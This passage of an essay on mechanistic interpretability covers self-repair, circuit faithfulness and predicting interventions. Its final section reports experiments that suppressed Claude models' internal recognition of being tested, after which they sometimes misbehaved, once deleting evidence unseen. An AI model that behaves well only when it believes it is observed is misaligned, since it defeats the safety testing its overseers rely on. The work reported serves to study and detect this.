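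A model that regains an ability after retraining may have learned it again or may have kept most of it all along. Deeb and Roger tested which was the case in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They took models that had been trained to forget certain facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the weights. The unlearning methods suppressed knowledge through training instead of deleting components, so the figure may not apply to ablated models.

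Of these responses, only retraining resembles what happened in the *egfl7* mutants, where damage led to lasting changes in other parts of the system. But retraining adjusts weights to reduce the model's prediction errors, whereas the fish responded to faulty mRNA whether or not they had lost the protein's function.

The timing of the damage matters as well. El-Brolosy and Stainier report that mice lacking the gene *Sirt1* throughout the body have no obvious liver defects, but mice lacking it only in their liver cells develop fatty livers. This may be because an animal without the gene from the start can compensate as it develops, though effects from other tissues could also explain the difference. There is the same difference in timing between a model trained without a head and a trained model that loses one. A backup head's response within one run depends on its current weights, which further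 training could change.

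## What a faithful circuit allows one to predict

Researchers usually check a circuit by ablating everything outside it and seeing whether what remains still behaves like the whole model. A circuit that passes this test reproduces the model's behaviour on the prompts they tried, but it may still mispredict what the model does on other prompts or when some of the circuit's own parts fail.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

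Wang and colleagues set three criteria for their name circuit. Let F(M) be the model's average logit difference on the task, and F(C) the circuit's. Let K be any subset of the circuit's components, and let M \ K and C \ K be the model and the circuit with K ablated.

- A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- It is complete if |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| is small for every choice of K. The size of this gap is the circuit's incompleteness.
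- It is minimal if, for every component v in it, there is some K such that ablating v on top of K changes the circuit's result a lot.

In the earlier network, head A adds 2 to the right answer's score, and head B adds 2 only when A's contribution is missing. Ablation sets a head's output to 0.

| Ablated as well | Whole network | Circuit of A alone | Circuit of B alone | Circuit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
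| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful, but someone who relied on the circuit of A alone would predict that ablating A brings the score to 0, when it stays at 2. The circuit of B alone is faithful even though B does nothing in the intact network, because running B by itself means ablating A, which switches B on. Testing faithfulness requires ablation, so self-repair can make a circuit perfectly faithful even if it plays no part in the ordinary run.

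The table also shows why the minimality test allows some set K of other components to be removed before a component is tested. In the circuit of A and B, ablating B matters only after A has been ablated. Gong and colleagues found that adding the heads picked out by conditional co-ablation roughly halved the incompleteness of a circuit in GPT-2 small.

Nobody can test completeness in full, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups of heads with the same role, and sets that a greedy search chose to make the gap between the circuit and the model large. Their circuit did well on the random sets and the groups, but the search found sets that produced a large gap.

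All three criteria also compare averages over prompts, so a circuit can satisfy them without matching the model on individual prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and −1 on another, so it gets the second one wrong. A circuit with logit differences of 1 and 2 has the same average, 1.5, but gets both right. The circuit is perfectly faithful by this measure, yet anyone who used it to predict the model's answer to the second prompt would be wrong.

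### Circuits that miss the model's errors

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared circuits with GPT-2 small prompt by prompt on the name task, separating the prompts the model gets right from the 884 out of 100,000 on which it chose the wrong name. One circuit was the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. The others came from automated searches that try to preserve all of the model's output probabilities, whether its answer is right or wrong, using as few connections between components as possible.

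They scored faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the result with every component ablated and 1 is the model's own average lead for the right name:

faithfulness = (circuit − all ablated) / (model − all ablated).

| Circuit (mean ablation) | Faithfulness | Same choice as the model when it is right | Same choice when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
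| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Two of the circuits score above 1, which means they favour the right name by more than the model does.

Because errors are so rare, overall agreement hides the problem. By these figures, the hand-built circuit makes the same choice as the model on 98.8 percent of all prompts, while a rule that always picks the right name would match the model on 99.1 percent and requires no knowledge of the network. A circuit can therefore predict behaviour better than a plain statement of the task only by predicting the model's errors.

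Circuits may match errors less often than correct answers because errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance could change. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model had given by equally narrow margins. This removed the gap for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions. A circuit with 2 percent of the connections matched 54.9 percent of the errors, 80.0 percent of all correct answers, and 46.7 percent of the equally close correct answers. But on the name task, a gap remained for every circuit in the table.

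Giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for what the hand-built circuit lacks. They restored the outputs of selected heads at particular token positions, making 63 additions, and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent. With random additions of the same kind, it was between 17 and 41 percent. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors but no longer matched 106 of the correct answers it had matched before, so overall agreement hardly changed and doesn't show the improvement on errors.

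Part of what was missing is information about the object being given. In a sentence that ends "gave a bone to", the restored heads pick up information from "bone". Replacing it with what they would have picked up from "snack" switched the larger circuit to the right name on 107 of the 137 recovered errors. When the S-inhibition heads were held at their earlier outputs, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects the choice of name largely through heads that were already in the circuit.

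The published algorithm for the name task uses only the names, so it implies that the object makes no difference. This is false for a small and fairly predictable set of prompts. The failure doesn't involve self-repair, because the claim is about the intact model on ordinary sentences.

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

Calling something "the addition circuit" suggests that ablating it would ruin addition and spare most other abilities. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name task and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they marked the 10 percent of components with the highest importance scores, and they defined the task's circuit as the components marked on at least half of its prompts.

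They then measured the circuits' consistency and specificity. Consistency is the share of a single prompt's marked components that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is how much more accuracy the task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's. The table gives both for two ways of scoring importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
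| Consistency (median) | 89% and 78% | 4% and 5% |
| Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers recur from prompt to prompt, but ablating the circuit for one task harms the other tasks nearly as much. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLP layers. Ablating these shows that the model needs its MLP layers, which was already known. A researcher could safely predict that ablating such a circuit will make the model fail at the task, but not that the model's other abilities will remain intact.

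Neuron circuits have the opposite weakness. Ablating them mainly harms the task they were identified for, so they can be used to predict average accuracy. But of every 100 neurons that matter on a particular prompt, about 96 are not in the task's circuit, so the circuit is of little use for predicting how the model handles that prompt. Circuits built from learned features had much the same problem in Gemma-2-2B, where they were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

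There were exceptions in both directions. Ablating the components that addition didn't share with another task removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. Ablating the neuron circuit for the name task left accuracy on that task unchanged. The second result is less surprising given that the mechanism Wang and colleagues found consists of attention heads, while these neurons are all in MLP layers.

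The choice of scoring method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components they shared divided by the number in either circuit. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Both methods are meant to find the components responsible for a behaviour, so at least one of them must often omit components that the other identifies as essential.

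### Many circuits for one behaviour

In a small enough network, researchers can list every circuit instead of relying on a search. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each could be read as logic gates in 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

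The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. It fell when the network had to compute several functions at once, but adding functions beyond four caused no noticeable further drop. A language model has vastly more components than these networks but also vastly more to compute, so it is hard to guess from these results how many explanations its circuits would have.

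Méloux and colleagues consider whether this is a problem. On a pragmatic view, several explanations can be acceptable as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That seems right, but equally faithful circuits can lead to different predictions. Suppose both heads in the two-route network need a signal from an earlier component U. One researcher describes the circuit as U and A, and another describes it as U and B. Both correctly predict the ordinary output and the score of 0 when U is ablated. If A is ablated instead, the first researcher expects a score of 0 and the second expects 2.

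The difference between two faithful circuits does not affect predictions about ordinary runs on the kind of prompt used to test them, or about interventions on something that both treat alike. It does matter when an intervention acts on a component that only one of them includes. It can also matter on other kinds of prompt, since the circuits have been shown to agree only on the kind tested.

Real models have such alternatives too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. He patched 12 selected neurons with their values from a question asking only for the first step. In three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the first-step answer (Simba instead of Scar) on 28 of 32 questions, whereas patching 12 random neurons never did.

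He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the model was less confident and on 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, but he chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

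Patching neurons 1 to 4 can make the model answer "Simba", and so can patching neurons 5 to 8, so neither set is necessary for changing the answer. The effect of patching a subset of the 12 neurons was also fairly predictable. Adding up the effects of the individual neurons and scaling the total down by about a fifth explained 84 to 90 percent of the variation. Prediction therefore works well here even though the explanation isn't unique. It works less well on other questions, where the same 12 neurons had much weaker effects.

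Yavuz also gives an example of a group of neurons that could mislead a researcher. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's margin on questions about capital cities by 27 percent. Zeroing random neurons had no such effect, the 12 neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect, and the result held on new questions. But replacing the neurons' outputs with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values hardly varied between questions. The neurons supply something like a constant that the answer relies on, and there is no sign that they carry information specific to Paris. A researcher who thought they stored the model's knowledge of capitals would wrongly predict that copying their values from a question about Stockholm would change the answer.

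### Are different circuits interchangeable?

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether the different circuits that searches find in language models are the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, then A B C, and the correct next word is D. The researchers searched for circuits using sets of words that ranged from rare to common and ran each search three times, which produced 75 circuits.

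In the largest model, two circuits shared under 40 percent of their connections on average, even when both came from words of the same frequency. But connections found for only one frequency range helped on the other ranges 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own range. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections common to most ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. These results are the study's evidence that the circuits all do the same computation. The study's tests did detect a difference when small transformers solved a purpose-built task in two separate ways.

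Two circuits can do the same computation with different accuracy. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were right on 92 percent of prompts with common words, while circuits found with common words were right on 72 percent of prompts with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the common-word circuits. Someone who used the smaller circuit to predict the model's accuracy on rare words would still be far off.

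Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for the name task in GPT-2 small. He varied the choices an analyst has to make, such as the search objective, the kind of ablation and the measure of success, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Half of the pairs of circuits shared at most 4 percent of their connections. The most common summary, from 41 percent of the circuits, was that the behaviour occurs mainly in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28 percent, was that it occurs in the late layers.

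To see whether the circuits were interchangeable anyway, Mahale checked whether they got the same prompts right. Simple agreement is misleading here, since two circuits that are each right on 90 percent of prompts would agree on 82 percent of them by chance. He therefore used Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The result was 0.015.

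This doesn't refute the other study, because many of the circuits were bad, and we can learn little about whether good circuits are equivalent from bad ones that fail in unrelated ways. A third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. Depending on circuit size, average accuracy ranged from 51 percent, about what guessing between two names would give, to 95 percent. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, chose their settings so that circuits would stay close to the model's output, and nearly all of theirs kept at least 80 percent of its accuracy.

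Still, Mahale found that kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including those where accuracy was high. Even the better circuits seem to fail on different prompts. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found about errors, and the two studies could be reconciled if circuits are interchangeable as accounts of how the model usually succeeds but are a poor guide to which prompts it will get wrong. Nobody has yet tested this directly by comparing equally faithful circuits with the model's errors across both tasks.

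A circuit's apparent quality also depends on which connections researchers keep when they run it. Researchers commonly keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. In the models Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections that the search had selected. Much of the behaviour then came from connections outside the circuit.

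### Predicting interventions from descriptions

A more direct test is whether someone given a description of a component can predict what an intervention on it will do. Erramilli's rule for combined ablations passed a test of this general kind, but it had been fitted to hundreds of measured ablations. Predicting an intervention's effect from a description of what the component does is harder.

The May 2026 Circuits Update in Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the usual description of a feature, a list of the texts that activate it most strongly, can fail to distinguish features that behave differently. In one example, two features both concern the colour green but promote and suppress completely different later features. One of them connects to features for writing colour codes in software.

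Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, gathered ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. They gave a language model a prompt and asked it to rank the features in a group by how likely each was to change the output when amplified. They report the average rank of the correct feature, where 0 means it always came first and 0.5 is the score expected from guessing. The last column converts these scores into a place in a group of five.

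| Information about each feature | Average rank | Average place out of five |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 | 2.8 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 | 2.8 |
| Texts, plus the later features it affects | 0.381 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.4 |

Knowing what a feature connects to helped more than knowing which tokens it promotes, so information about circuits improves predictions. The improvement is modest, as the Circuits Update acknowledges. The test was hard, though, because the groups contained features chosen for looking alike. Descriptions would presumably do better at distinguishing a feature for green from one for French. Ten groups are also too few to put much weight on the exact figures.

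Descriptions did better on a task that required a coarser distinction. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues on a classifier meant to recognise people's professions. Gender always matched profession in its training data, so it had learned to rely on gender. The researchers found the features that influenced its output, and a person read through them and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. In Pythia-70M, ablating these 55 of the 67 features raised accuracy on balanced data from 24 to 76 percent for the group the classifier handled worst. Ablating 55 random features left it at 24 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 18 to 50 percent.

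By interpreting the features, the person in effect predicted what would happen without them, and the prediction was largely right. But that person knew which unwanted cue to look for, and the intervention only had to work on average. In Gemma, a classifier built from 20 hand-picked keywords did much better, at 87 percent, without ablating anything.

Some methods for building feature circuits add whatever the features fail to reproduce as a fixed error term, so that the circuit matches the model exactly on a given prompt. Because this match is guaranteed, it is not evidence that the explanation is right. Shi and colleagues point out that these methods also freeze the attention weights. The resulting circuit would therefore miss self-repair that works through a change in attention, as it does in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small.

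### Models trained to predict their own patching results

Researchers can train a model to make the prediction, rather than write a description for people to use. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict how activation patching would affect the original.

In one example, the prompt is "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers overwrite the residual stream at one token, across a quarter of the layers, with values from "Rome is the capital of". The trained copy receives the prompt, the location of the patch and the patched-in vector, and must predict whether the answer will change and what the new answer will be. The researchers compared it with Llama-3.1-8B, trained in the same way to predict Qwen's results, and with Qwen3-8B before any such training.

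| | Exactly right | Whether the answer changes (F1) | What the answer becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 80.2 | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 73.9 | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 24.4 | 18.8% |

F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight here to cases with and without a change.

The 5 percent is a weak baseline. The researchers balanced the data so that the patch changed the answer in half of the cases. Someone who knew the model's ordinary answer and always predicted no change would therefore be exactly right about half the time. By that standard, 64 percent is a real but limited success. The F1 score is more impressive, because always predicting no change would score only 33.

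Li and colleagues take the ten-point lead over Llama as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. Another of their experiments suggests that the advantage comes from having similar internal states. The closely related Llama-3-8B described features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did somewhat worse.

Predictions about changed inputs were more accurate than predictions about changed internal states. In a separate test, the trained Qwen model predicted how the original model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint such as "Hint: A" were removed from the prompt. It was exactly right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for Llama and 8.9 percent for the untrained model.

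These results show that a model can learn to anticipate many interventions on a network like itself. They are less informative about self-repair, because overwriting the whole residual stream at a token is a much larger change than ablating one head and leaves less of the original signal for a backup to use. The trained model also predicts a patch's effect without explaining the mechanism, so people can't work out from its answer what a different patch would do. They would have to query the model again or run the patch, which takes about as much computation.

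## The argument that self-repair undermines counterfactual claims

Hidden backups, interactions between heads and faithful circuits that miss the model's errors all raise the same doubt about mechanistic explanation. A sceptic could put it like this:

1. The mechanistic accounts in use are partial, and researchers find them in intact models on narrow sets of prompts.
2. When something changes, parts of the network outside the account alter their contributions enough to overturn its predictions.
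3. The account does not show which parts will do so, or by how much.
4. It therefore supports no counterfactual claim beyond the cases researchers used to build it, and adds little to testing the model's behaviour.

Researchers have defended parts of this argument more often than the whole. Joshi and colleagues come closest to the conclusion, because they hold that the usual evidence leaves counterfactual claims largely unverifiable. Gong and colleagues give the best support for premise 3, but they conclude only that an explanation of a self-repairing model has to include the backups.

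Erramilli, like Ahmad and colleagues, in effect opposes this argument, since both predicted the results of interventions they had not used to fit their rules. The AI company Anthropic does too. Its 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with that model, recommended making audits of a model's internals a standard part of testing before release.

Premise 2 could mean that compensation overturns an account's predictions under every change, or only under some. If it means every change, the conclusion follows, but the premise is false, because Erramilli could predict the combined effect of small pushes on Qwen-2.5-7B almost perfectly by adding up their separate effects. If it means only some changes, the premise is true, but it shows only that nobody should trust an account's predictions without checking them. This is much weaker than the conclusion that the account supports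 no predictions.

### Making the account larger

Nobody disputes that the accounts are partial. The obvious remedy is to make them larger. Doing so for the name circuit helped with both its missing backups and the model's errors, but we can't tell from a larger circuit alone whether it is large enough.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post about a toy network, suggests looking for the parts a proposed circuit is missing by testing the rest of the network. It describes four tests that swap activity between a run on a clean input and a run on a corrupted one. Two swap the circuit's activity, and the other two swap the activity of everything else. Several candidate circuits scored perfectly on the first two, and only swapping the rest of the network singled out one of them. If the rest of the network can restore the right answer without the circuit, the circuit has left out a route.

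This would catch a second route that is always active, but it could miss a pure backup. A backup that is inactive in the clean run contributes nothing when a researcher copies its clean output into the corrupted run. The winning set of components in the toy network also allowed several different sets of connections, and none of the four tests could distinguish them.

A partial account gives wrong predictions about a change only if something it leaves out responds to that change. So Premise 1, though true, does little by itself to undermine counterfactual claims.

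### When compensation changes the answer

Whether compensation overturns a prediction depends on what was predicted. On Gong and colleagues' prompts, ablating the three name movers reduced the right name's average lead from 2.57 to 2.29. Anyone who thought these heads produced the lead would have expected it to disappear, but the weaker prediction that it would shrink would have been correct.

The usual objection to premise 2 is that repair is mostly partial. Suppose the right answer leads by L, an ablated head has a direct effect of d on that lead, and the rest of the network restores a share r of the loss. The new lead is

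L − (1 − r)d.

If we ignore repair, we predict L − d instead. The two predictions give different winning answers only if L lies between (1 − r)d and d. The table is for a head with a direct effect of 1.5 and uses two of the shares reported earlier, 32 percent for Pythia-12B on the name task and about 70 percent for the middle layers of the Chinchilla model.

| Share restored | Leads for which the account predicts the wrong answer |
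|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 32% | 1.02 to 1.50 |
| 70% | 0.45 to 1.50 |
| 100% | 0 to 1.50 |

With partial repair, many predictions about which answer wins therefore still hold, but nearly every prediction about the size of the lead is wrong. The calculation also assumes that repair restores a fixed share of the loss, whereas Rushing and Nanda found that repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss.

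That variation gives the sceptic a good reply, because many safety claims are about rare failures. Suppose a developer claims that disabling some component would stop a model from giving instructions for a weapon. If the network compensates fully on one prompt in a hundred, the average effect of disabling the component could look excellent even though the claim is false, since the model would still give the instructions on those prompts. The fact that repair is partial therefore defends claims about typical behaviour better than claims that something would never happen.

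### Measuring what the account leaves out

Premise 3 is true of an account that only lists heads and their roles, because measurements of the intact model can miss a dormant backup, as Gong and colleagues proved.

But a researcher can measure compensation even if the original account says nothing about it. To check the heads their method had found, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the found heads at their original outputs. The right name's lead fell sharply. Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines are another such measurement. Researchers can then add the measured responses to the account.

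The sceptic can object that this concedes the point, because the account was supposed to predict the results of interventions and now needs interventions before it can predict anything. If researchers have to run every case to learn how the network compensates, they are only recording results, not predicting them.

They do not have to run every case, though. The three groups of heads in Erramilli's experiment contain 13 heads, which can be ablated in 8,192 combinations. He fitted his rule to fewer than 200 of these, and it predicted untested combinations well. These predictions are counterfactual claims about cases not used to build the account, so the argument's conclusion is too strong.

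The claim is also narrow, covering only mean ablation of those 13 heads on one sentence template. A researcher who states such a range and tests the rule on new cases inside it has answered the sceptic for that range, but the sceptic's argument still holds outside it. It is still unclear whether researchers can establish ranges that cover the claims people care about, since most of those claims are not about ablated heads.

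### Inputs that weaken the usual route

Most counterfactual claims of practical interest are about prompts that nobody has tried, since users of a deployed model change its prompts, not its attention heads. Developers do sometimes damage components, for example by rounding weights to save memory. But on a new prompt, every component works as it did in training, so there is no missing component for the others to compensate for.

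A prompt can still weaken the usual route much as an ablation does. Suppose a misspelling of "Mary" halves the signal from the name movers. Later heads respond to a weak signal in the same way whatever weakened it. If the linear relationships that Ahmad and colleagues found also hold here, the backup heads will promote the name more and the negative heads will suppress it less. Researchers who had worked out the circuit on clean sentences would then underestimate how well the model handles the misspelling. This is a prediction from the ablation results, and it would be easy to test with misspelt names.

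The closest evidence comes from *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026), which studies how models recover from damaged inputs. Garg and Beck trained two small transformers, with attention heads but no MLP layers, to continue intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then overwrote part of each test sequence and checked whether the model still gave the right next number. The larger one, with ten layers, still got at least half the answers right with up to 40 percent of positions damaged. They also tested five ordinary language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with deleted, replaced or misspelt words, or with irrelevant sentences mixed in.

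To find where the recovery took place, Garg and Beck ran the damaged input and restored the activity at chosen positions to its value from the clean run. In the first layer of the ten-layer model, restoring a damaged position changed the right answer's score about 20 times as much as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring undamaged positions had the larger effect, and near the final layer almost all of the effect came from restoring the last position. The ordinary models showed the same shift. Some of this shift would happen in any transformer, because information has to reach the last position before the model can use it to predict the next token.

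Garg and Beck treat this recovery as related to self-repair but distinct from it, which seems right. A sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8 repeats its rule at every step, so a model can still work out the next number after losing several of the others. The spare information is in the text, and using it need not involve any backup component. Ablating half or all of the heads in a layer also left the arithmetic model's accuracy on damaged sequences close to normal, which suggests that recovery does not depend on a few special heads. But that result is averaged over layers, so it could hide one layer where the heads were essential.

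Another of their measurements bears more directly on prediction. Let e be the difference that the damage makes to the residual stream at the last position. If the rest of the network responded linearly, adding a fraction α of e would change the answer's score by

α × (slope of the score along e).

At a quarter of the full difference, this rule worked well whether or not the model recovered. At the full difference in the final layer, its errors were six to eight times as large on inputs where the model failed as on those where it recovered. Simple rules about how effects add up may therefore be least accurate on the failures that people most want to predict.

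Failures were still partly predictable by other means. Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier to predict them from the model's state after its first layer, before it had written anything. The classifier gave a failure a higher risk score than a success 78 percent of the time on average. Flagging the riskiest tenth of the inputs caught between 16 and 33 percent of all failures, depending on the model. These figures pool lightly and heavily damaged inputs, so the classifier may partly be detecting how badly an input is damaged. Even so, it makes useful predictions about new inputs without an account of the mechanism.

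### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

Researchers can check most claims about new inputs by running the inputs, which lets them test explanations on a large scale. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) did this with an AI investigator that searched a model's answers for odd behaviour and then edited the prompt to find the cause.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 attempt in 30 was wrong. The original names apparently led the model to treat the inputs as the ends of a range.

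Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test of interpretability tools. A second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely it was that the edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it shifted its frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15. In some conditions, Opus could also put up to five queries to a tool that describes the activity inside the model that gave the answer. They tried three tools:

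- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity
- a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free description of that activity
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity down into features and gives each one a short label.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either model tested. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Opus. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other in 0.6 percent of cases.

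This is good evidence for the last part of the argument's conclusion, that looking inside the model adds little to behavioural testing, but it doesn't show whether self-repair is the reason. The tools only read the model's activity. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately excluded patching and steering because these would come close to running the experiment, and they acknowledge that causal questions may need access to weights or circuits. A good circuit might have done better, although no one yet has circuits for thousands of odd behaviours in ordinary conversations.

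The same kinds of tools have clearly helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or a strange habit and an investigator had to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because an implanted habit shows up inside the model as a concept with no source in the prompt. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt, so the related concepts inside the model don't look out of place.

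Defenders of the tools often say that their main use is to suggest hypotheses to test in other ways. But in four published cases that Karvonen and colleagues examined, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with answers in the original language. Four cases are too few to settle whether the tools are needed to suggest hypotheses, and even when the cause is easy to guess, there may be other plausible guesses that take work to rule out.

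Models learned to make these predictions from behavioural data alone. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the results of edits to the models' own prompts, and both became about as good as Opus at predicting the effects of new edits. A different model trained on the same results did equally well, so models had no advantage in predicting themselves here, unlike in Li and colleagues' study.

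Each of these investigations cost only a dollar or two. When claims about inputs can be tested that cheaply, a mechanistic account adds little to them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that interpretability matters most where no such test exists, for example when asking whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised that it was being tested.

### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

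Developers test models in invented scenarios before release, and recent models often write that a scenario looks like a test. A model that behaves well in tests might behave worse when it treats a situation as real. Writing another test scenario may not help, because the model may recognise that one too. Developers have therefore tried to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and observe how it behaves. They use the result to infer how the model would behave on inputs they can't easily create.

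The most detailed published results come from Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers first looked for directions in the residual stream that seemed to represent the model's recognition that it was being tested. Ten of the fourteen directions were features for ideas such as fake content, fiction or living in a simulation, and the other four came from pairs of prompts. For instance, the researchers took the model's activity on a sentence describing it as an AI undergoing testing and subtracted its activity on a sentence describing it as an AI having a conversation.

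They then subtracted one of these vectors from the residual stream at every token while the model responded. If h is the stream, v the vector and s the strength, the new stream is

h′ = h − s × v.

This shifts the model's state by a fixed amount rather than setting the recognition signal to zero. Suppose the signal is 3 on an obvious test and 1 on a subtle one (these numbers are invented). A push of 2 leaves a signal of 1 on the obvious test and −1 on the subtle test, which may be further towards "real" than any ordinary conversation. As with mean ablation, the same setting is effectively a different strength of intervention on each prompt.

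The main test used 100 scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. Normally, Sonnet 4.5 said in over 80 percent of them that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved in none. Every vector made it mention testing less often. With the most effective vectors, it misbehaved in 8 or 9 percent of the scenarios, and with most of the others in between 0 and 5 percent. Ten random features of the same size as the chosen ones produced no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4, with nothing suppressed, misbehaved in about 11 percent.

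The random features make it unlikely that just any strong push would have had this effect. They are a fair control for the ten chosen features but a weaker one for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because Anthropic did not standardise the sizes of those vectors. Anthropic also considers whether a vector might represent ethical behaviour as well as recognition of tests, which would make the model behave worse for an uninteresting reason. It thinks this is unlikely because neither the prompts nor the features refer to good or bad conduct, but it cannot rule it out.

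Another difficulty appears in a scenario where the model had been sharing a company's private techniques with students and could delete the evidence unseen. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. With the vector for testing suppressed, it deleted the files while doing its routine tasks and gave no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves in these scenarios. It might have been acting as it would in a real situation, or the suppression might have made it reason less well.

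Some evidence avoids this problem because it comes from states the model reached without intervention. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, Anthropic found that features for recognising tests were slightly more active when the model behaved well, even among responses that never mentioned a test. The correlation was weak, and it does not show that the features caused the good behaviour.

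Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models, with different vectors and controls. For Claude Opus 4.5, it suppressed vectors from the middle layer. For Claude Opus 4.6 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it applied them at every layer. In all three cases, it chose roughly the greatest strength that did not produce garbled or strange responses. The "audits" in the table are conversations in which another AI model sets up a wide range of situations and a model scores how Claude behaves.

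| Model | Vectors suppressed | Controls | Effect on misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10 features, 4 from prompt pairs | 10 random features | From 0 to at most 8–9% in 100 tempting scenarios; 0 with controls |
| Opus 4.5 | Features and vectors from prompt pairs | Random features | Modest rise in audits, with a similar but weaker rise from controls |
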